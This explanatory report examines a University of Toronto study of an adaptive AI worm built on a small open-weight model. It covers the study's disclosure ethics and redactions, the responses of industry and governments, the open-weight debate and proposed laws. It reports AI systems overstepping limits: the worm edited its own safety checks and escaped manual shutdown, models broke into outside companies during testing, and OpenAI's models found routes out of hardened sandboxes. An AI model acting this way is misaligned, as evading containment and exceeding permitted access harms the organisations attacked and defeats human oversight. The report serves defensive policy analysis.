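Guan and colleagues consulted several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before they released the paper. U of T Engineering News describes the government bodies as national science, security and defence organizations but does not name them. Canada's defence research agency was a partner in one of the project's grants, but the researchers do not say whether it was one of them.

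According to the ethics statement, these conversations influenced how the team contained the worm, reviewed the paper, planned access to the code and chose what to publish. The team also asked university officials to help protect its equipment from attackers, because anyone who stole the code would not need the paper. The team edited the manuscript heavily before release and invited other governments to get in touch.

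The researchers say they asked the government bodies for advice, but this doesn't mean the bodies gave their approval. Neither the bodies' names nor their advice is public, so outsiders can't tell whether any official argued for withholding more or for not publishing at all.

Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and wait for a patch before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This practice works poorly for the worm because it exploits many flaws and settings in different products, most of them already public, so no single company could fix the problem during a delay.

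### The case for publishing

On their web page, Guan and colleagues write that similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including by criminals and state hackers, and that "not disclosing these findings would be unethical". U of T Engineering News also reports that such work is well understood to be happening "behind closed doors". Neither source gives evidence of a specific secret project.

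There is good evidence that others were working openly on similar systems. Palisade Research published its self-copying experiment less than a month before the Toronto paper, as a Hacker News user pointed out in a discussion of the university's announcement. AFP, in its article on eNCA, calls Anthropic's October warning the latest in a series of studies. Given this work, silence from the Toronto researchers would have been unlikely to keep the idea secret for long, though the work does not show that criminals were building a worm.

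Other work also weakens the case for publishing, because defenders could have learned of the danger from those studies. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals would need 12 months to build an adaptive worm without the Toronto paper and nine months with it. If defenders would otherwise do nothing until the first attack, publication gives them nine months to prepare instead of none. If Palisade's study had already prompted them to start, publication cuts their time from 12 months to nine. The decision depends on how much the paper helps each side.

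Many experts had dismissed small models, and Palisade's experiment had not tested whether one could spread through a varied network. This is the strongest reason to think the paper helped defenders.

Papernot told Adina Bresge of U of T News in September that defenders already know many of the steps they need to take (*U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, 2026). He thought it would be easier to invest in basic measures, such as stronger logins and better protection of critical systems, than to hope for a sophisticated AI defence. If he is right, the paper is useful to most organisations mainly as a reason to act, since its advice is familiar.

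Papernot argued more broadly for transparency. He said that universities could test powerful AI systems in contained environments and report honestly on what they find, so that the public would not have to take companies at their word. At present, he said, people are "relying on trust instead of proof". Other researchers are in a similar position with his own team's results until they can examine the code. His lab has a better reason for secrecy than protecting a product, but the standard he sets for companies is a reason to open the access scheme soon.

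### The case against

A public demonstration can encourage imitators even if it leaves out the instructions. Before June, a criminal group considering such a worm could not know whether a small free model would be good enough. Readers of the paper now know, despite its redactions. Guan and colleagues accept that malicious actors could use their methods and that society could suffer operational and financial damage. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the harms, but do not estimate either.

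Redaction also makes the results harder to evaluate. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to its harness, the part they describe least fully. The harness gave the model written guidance on attack techniques, and the same team wrote that guidance and planted the weaknesses on FakeCorp. Without seeing the guidance, readers can't check whether it happened to suit those weaknesses closely. If it did, the worm would do worse on an unfamiliar network.

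Access to the experimental data is also restricted, so outsiders can't resolve the small inconsistencies in the paper's counts or recheck the other language model's judgements about whether the worm had identified the right weakness and why its attacks failed. The paper is described in its own text as a "public version", so a fuller one presumably exists, and the peer reviewers may have it.

Readers can check some claims despite the redactions. The model's name is secret, but it was released in 2025, so its training data could not have included flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. Palisade's results with named models also make it plausible that a model of this size could break into a machine and copy itself.

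### Few public objections

No prominent security or AI-safety specialist appears to have publicly opposed the paper's release. The sceptics who commented in June, including Michael Agee, Jamieson O'Reilly and Dan Lahav, disputed how well the worm would work in practice but did not argue that the team should have kept it secret.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggested that people may need to respond to such worms by releasing their own AI agents onto the internet, to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. That would raise ethical problems, since a defensive agent that entered other people's machines without permission would also be intruding.

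The clearest objections came from anonymous users in the Hacker News discussion, which had 38 comments. One argued that the danger was too obvious to need a demonstration. This user thought a useful experiment would have compared two identical networks, one with an AI defender and one without, and accused the team of publishing the dangerous part and leaving out the useful part. Another mocked the idea that vetted researchers' promises would keep the code from leaking.

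Other users replied that measuring a threat is different from speculating about it, and that defenders should not have to learn about a worm from its first attack. The criticism that the result was obvious is weak, given how many evaluators had considered small models incapable. The complaint that the study had no defender is stronger. A comparison that included one would have given security teams evidence about which measures work, while telling attackers little they could not guess. It might also have made the threat look smaller, which would be useful to know.

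The lack of named critics does not prove that the decision was right, because people who thought the paper dangerous had a reason not to draw attention to it, and the government bodies gave their advice in private.

### Proposed rules for future research

Guan and colleagues found no existing procedures for research like theirs, so they and the university designed new ones. Their ethics statement follows the approach of USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, which asks researchers to identify who could be affected, weigh benefits against harms and explain their precautions. The team now wants the field to agree on standards in three areas.

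They first address containment, recommending that independent reviewers assess it separately from an experiment's scientific merit and that the standards set minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and kill switches. They also propose a general rule that code an AI agent controls must never be responsible for confining that agent. The Toronto tests support both proposals. The worm edited its own safety checks, so a kill switch inside a virtual machine would have been unreliable, and the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand and failed.

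Reviewing experiments before they begin would also be more useful than reviewing papers before publication, because an escaped worm could do harm whether or not anyone wrote about it. In July, AI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a concrete example of that danger. A rule limited to universities would miss much of the risk, since AI companies run such tests too.

The second area is redaction, where Guan and colleagues want common criteria for deciding which details to withhold, so that each team doesn't have to find its own balance between reproducibility and misuse. They do not propose specific criteria. Their own choices suggest one possible test, whether a detail helps readers judge the evidence more than it helps someone build a worm. The list of planted weaknesses easily passes that test, but the harness is harder to judge because it matters a great deal for both purposes.

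The third is access for vetted researchers under agreed conditions. This would ease the conflict over redaction, since a few qualified people could check what the public can't see. It would work only if the scheme opens and the people it admits are independent enough to report unwelcome results.

For all three, Guan and colleagues suggest borrowing from coordinated disclosure and from biosecurity, where institutions review some research on dangerous organisms for possible misuse. Biologists face a similar choice when an experiment could help both vaccine developers and attackers, and they have experience reviewing such work before it is complete.

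The comparison is less helpful for enforcement. A laboratory that works with a dangerous virus needs samples, specialist equipment and trained staff, all of which regulators can inspect. A worm researcher needs a rented GPU and a model anyone can download, and leaked code can be copied freely. Universities, funders and journals could still enforce the standards among researchers who depend on them, but not among criminals and private hobbyists.

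## What the security industry and governments did

Governments and companies did a lot of work on AI and hacking in the six months after the Toronto paper, but little of it was about the worm. Officials mostly warned about the strongest commercial models, and AI companies worked on containing their own systems after some of them had broken into outside organisations during tests. Those who addressed the worm directly were mainly academics, analysts and heads of security firms, and they offered advice.

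### Official warnings

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint statement on AI on 22 June, 20 days after the paper, but did not mention the worm in it. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. The signatories included the acting director of CISA, the chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the NSA's head of cybersecurity. The agency heads expected AI to transform both attack and defence within months. They told company leaders to patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, isolate machines that do not need outside connections and rehearse their response to a break-in.

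Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) gave similar advice to Canadian organisations, again without naming the worm. The agency warned that AI is leaving defenders less time to react, sometimes only hours instead of days or weeks. It also disclosed that it takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for Mythos.

A company that followed this advice would be much better protected against the Toronto worm, since the Canadian list includes patching software promptly, multifactor authentication and network segmentation. The agencies' description of the threat fits the worm less well, because they wrote about frontier models, the most capable ones, whereas Papernot's team had shown what a small free model could do. A manager who read only the official statements could conclude that the danger depends on who has access to the best models.

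CISA, the NCSC and legislators are not known to have issued separate guidance naming the worm. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat* (2026) names it, but is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

Governments may have acted on the work despite the lack of public guidance. Papernot's team shared its findings with Canadian security and defence bodies before publication, but nobody has published what those bodies did with them. Agencies also usually issue alerts about a specific flaw to patch or attacker to look for. The prototype exploited many flaws and existed only in a laboratory, so agencies had little to add to their usual advice.

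### Remedies from the industry

In the University of Toronto announcement, Papernot told people to install updates, use strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication, and he urged IT staff to fix settings that leave systems exposed. Outside specialists disagreed about what would make organisations take these steps.

Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute told Goldman that most security staff already know what they should be doing but work for organisations that chronically underfund them. He praised Mythos because it had led companies to spend "literally millions of dollars finding and fixing bugs", and hoped the worm would persuade others to do the same. He accepted that a company can spend too much on security, but thought the right amount had recently gone up.

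Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the AI security start-up RunSybil and was OpenAI's first security employee, told Goldman that spending might not be the basic problem. Most organisations already have more flaws than they can fix, he said, so they need to know which ones would let an attacker take control.

Suppose a company has 1,000 unfixed flaws, 50 of which open a way to an important system, and its staff can fix 100 a month. If they choose at random, they will fix about five of the 50 in a month. Doubling the budget would raise that to about ten. With a ranking that puts only half of the dangerous flaws in its top 100, they would fix 25 with the same 100 repairs. On these invented figures, Herbert-Voss's remedy is the better first step, but it depends on the ranking. A list of flaws that criminals have used before is a poor guide to a worm that writes its own attacks, so a company would have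 to find out which machines on its own network lead to the important ones. That takes skilled staff or a product like the ones Herbert-Voss's industry sells, so McGraw's question of money remains.

David Lie of the University of Toronto wanted Anthropic to give more organisations access to Mythos so that people could use it to fix vulnerabilities, according to the New York Times report reprinted by The Star. Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would add 150 organisations to the original 40 or so. The Toronto paper came out that night, so the announcement was probably not a response to it.

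Mythos is best known for finding unknown flaws, which the Toronto worm did not use. Giving it to more defenders would help against this worm only if they also used it to find known flaws and bad settings, and then fixed them. Guan and colleagues recommend AI-assisted security testing for this purpose, but warn that finding problems is not enough unless owners can act on them quickly.

Access also depended on the US government, which had placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, executives and technical leaders from the United States and allied countries asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that AI had made it far easier to find flaws and write attacks.

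On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made a request similar to Lie's. They asked AI companies to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals, and asked governments to help fund and coordinate defence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies said organisations had only months to prepare.

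Many of the signatories would profit if organisations took this advice. SiliconANGLE points out that most of the vendors on the list, including OpenAI, already sell AI security products. It also quotes a critic, Gallagher, who compared a company that issues such warnings while releasing stronger models to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers".

In *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* (2026), an analyst at the research and advisory firm Forrester thought the worm prototype would probably have been easy to detect in a working company, but that a criminal's version might not be. The analyst recommended segmentation, decoy machines and "virtual patching", which blocks attacks on a flaw from outside a program when nobody can update the program itself. The analyst also advised companies to keep an inventory of their AI agents and remove any they cannot monitor. The article ends by offering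 guidance sessions to Forrester's clients.

Decoys suit this threat well because a worm exploring an unfamiliar network has to approach machines to learn what they are. Suppose a company adds three convincing decoys to a network of 33 hosts and the worm picks its targets at random. After it has approached ten different machines, the chance that at least one was a decoy is 1 − (26 × 25 × 24)/(36 × 35 × 34), or about 64%. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy, so an alert from one is rarely false.

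The inventory of AI agents is less relevant. It would help a company control the agents its own staff have installed, but an attacker would not register the worm. Virtual patching is useful for old equipment, though each rule covers a particular flaw or type of attack and does not protect against the use of a reused password.

Forrester's analyst also misread the timing, adding the 15 runs together and presenting the total of 2,520 hours as how long the worm took. The runs were separate, and the researchers limited each to seven days.

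| Adviser | Main remedy | Interest in the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gary McGraw | More money for fixing software | Heads a nonprofit |
| Ari Herbert-Voss | Better choice of which flaws to fix | Heads an AI security company |
| David Lie | Wider access to Mythos | University professor; Anthropic sells the model |
| Signatories of the August letter | Wider access to strong models, public money for defence | Many sell the models or security products |
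| Forrester | Segmentation, decoys, virtual patching, control of AI agents | Sells advice on these subjects |

Security vendors' advice may be right even when they profit from it. Guan and colleagues and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommend segmentation, and neither sells it. There is less independent support for buying new AI products to stop this worm, since nobody has published a test of one against it.

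### The dispute over open-weight models

Papernot opposes stopping companies from publishing free, open-weight models, even though attackers could build a worm around one. He accepts that people can misuse widely available technology, but he argues that researchers need these models to build defences and should have more access to advanced AI.

His own experiment supports his position. A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so his team would have had to connect the laboratory to the internet to use one, and the developer could have refused the requests or changed the model halfway through. With an open-weight model, the team kept the worm isolated from the internet and used the same model in every run.

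The argument for open weights is weaker for everyday defence. A hospital that wants to find insecure settings in its own systems can use a closed model through a supplier, and the strongest closed models are better at this than open ones. Open weights matter most to researchers who study attacks and to organisations that cannot send private data to an outside company.

The best case for restricting the release of model weights is that each release may give attackers a permanent upgrade. New models make existing attack software better, as Palisade's experiment showed. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to help criminals, but nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.

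This is a reason to test open-weight models before release, since finding a problem afterwards is much less useful, but it does not show that they do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would make worms much easier to build and cause $10 billion in damage, and that a three-month test would have a 50% chance of catching such a model. Testing would then prevent an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $500 million in damage. If the model would benefit its users by $1 billion a year, a three-month delay would cost them $250 million, so the test would be worth it.

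These figures are invented, but they show that the decision depends on whether an equally capable model is already free to download. If one is, attackers can use it, and the test prevents almost no damage. Testing is worth most for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability.

A test is also of little use unless someone can act on the result. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its planned release, but they had no evident power to stop a Chinese company from publishing it. If a developer agreed to wait, the delay could help defenders. The four-month head start in GovAI's survey is nearly three times Verizon's median of 43 days for fully patching a flaw, so many organisations would have time to fix the flaws the model found, though the slowest would not.

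Restrictions and testing can do little about a model that people have already downloaded, such as the 2025 model Papernot's team used. Even a ban by every government would mainly affect law-abiding researchers, because criminals would keep their copies. A ban on future releases could still deny attackers better models, which matters because faulty code was the main reason the worm's attacks failed.

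Such a ban would need international agreement to work, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models and an American law would not stop them. In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were "distilling" American frontier models, or using their answers to train other models, on an industrial scale. If these companies then publish the weights of the models they train, anyone can download some of the abilities of closed models for free.

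Testing models after release is still useful because it shows defenders what attackers can now use. Guan and colleagues call for rigorous, transparent evaluation of open and closed models.

### What Papernot asked for in October

In the October interview published by eNCA, Papernot made three recommendations for the near future. Developers should keep new AI models disconnected from the internet during initial testing. An international body should standardise how companies train and contain models. Governments should make security incident reporting mandatory, because the public now learns only what developers choose to release. He said researchers need details of incidents to build countermeasures quickly.

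The recommendations follow *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories. They included Papernot and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Papernot also has a role close to government, as one of two leaders of the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

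The scientists wrote the letter about accidents at AI companies and did not mention the worm. After OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta reported that one of its models had got onto the internet and hacked another company. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in a test of its cyber abilities.

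The signatories recognise that the models may have behaved unpredictably or the companies may have neglected standard precautions, and they want work on both problems. The experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) lean towards the second explanation, arguing that familiar security controls and policies can largely contain AI agents.

The letter is more specific than the interview. Its first recommendation covers only "cyber-capable" models, which would start out disconnected. The proposed international body would develop standards for safely giving these models more access, including to the internet. It would also keep a record of containment failures, which companies would have to report and which would eventually become public.

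These measures would do little to stop a criminal from releasing a worm, since a criminal with a downloaded model would not test it offline for the public's safety or report to an international body. They address the risk that a model breaks out of a company's test and attacks other systems with no criminal behind it. Mandatory reporting comes closest to covering both cases, because an account of how an AI agent broke into a real company could help defenders recognise a worm that used the same methods. But the letter's reporting rule applies to containment failures, so it would not require a hospital to report an adaptive worm it found on its network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks organisations to report suspected incidents, but its June statement did not require them to.

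### What had changed by December

| Recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test new models offline | OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access |
| Create an international body | Canada has discussed a related idea with other G7 countries |
| Make incident reporting mandatory | Three US states have enacted laws on it; federal bills are pending |

OpenAI has gone furthest on the first. On 23 October it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved the training and evaluation of its frontier models to offline environments. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had by then resumed internal use of its most advanced systems and restarted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

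*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) traces the change to the company's own series of incidents. OpenAI announced it ten days after the scientists' letter, and a project of this size would be hard to complete in that time. None of these accounts connects the change to the worm.

OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. It reports that they found several weaknesses, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Papernot's team had used similar barriers to contain its worm, so these results support the team's warning that future experiments will need more layers of containment.

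OpenAI's fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on 18 November and covers research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Such an order works because OpenAI controls the machines, so it could not stop an open-weight model running on hardware that a worm has captured.

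OpenAI has done this voluntarily and could reverse it. The same was true of its disclosures in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company described six more cases that month and set up an internal process for reporting safety problems. Papernot complained that outsiders depend on such choices.

The proposal for an international body has made the least progress. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to other G7 countries about a "technology stability board" to evaluate AI models. That was before the scientists published their letter, and no such board appears to exist yet.

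Reporting rules are further along. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act of July would have added national rules on reporting and independent audits. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". A law with that focus could easily miss a model small enough to run on one GPU, the kind that drove the Toronto worm.

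*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills in Congress as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.
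- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even the companies' own staff used them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

The power to block a release could matter for open-weight models because it applies before anyone can download them, but it would work only on companies subject to American law. The liability rule seems aimed at accidents like the one at Hugging Face. It is unclear from Hashim and colleagues' description whether the rule would also cover a worm, since a criminal who tells a model to spread intends the result.

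The SAFE AI Act's timing is another difficulty. The act would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. By AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, open-weight models would match the closed models of December 2026 by about July 2027, a year before the measures began.
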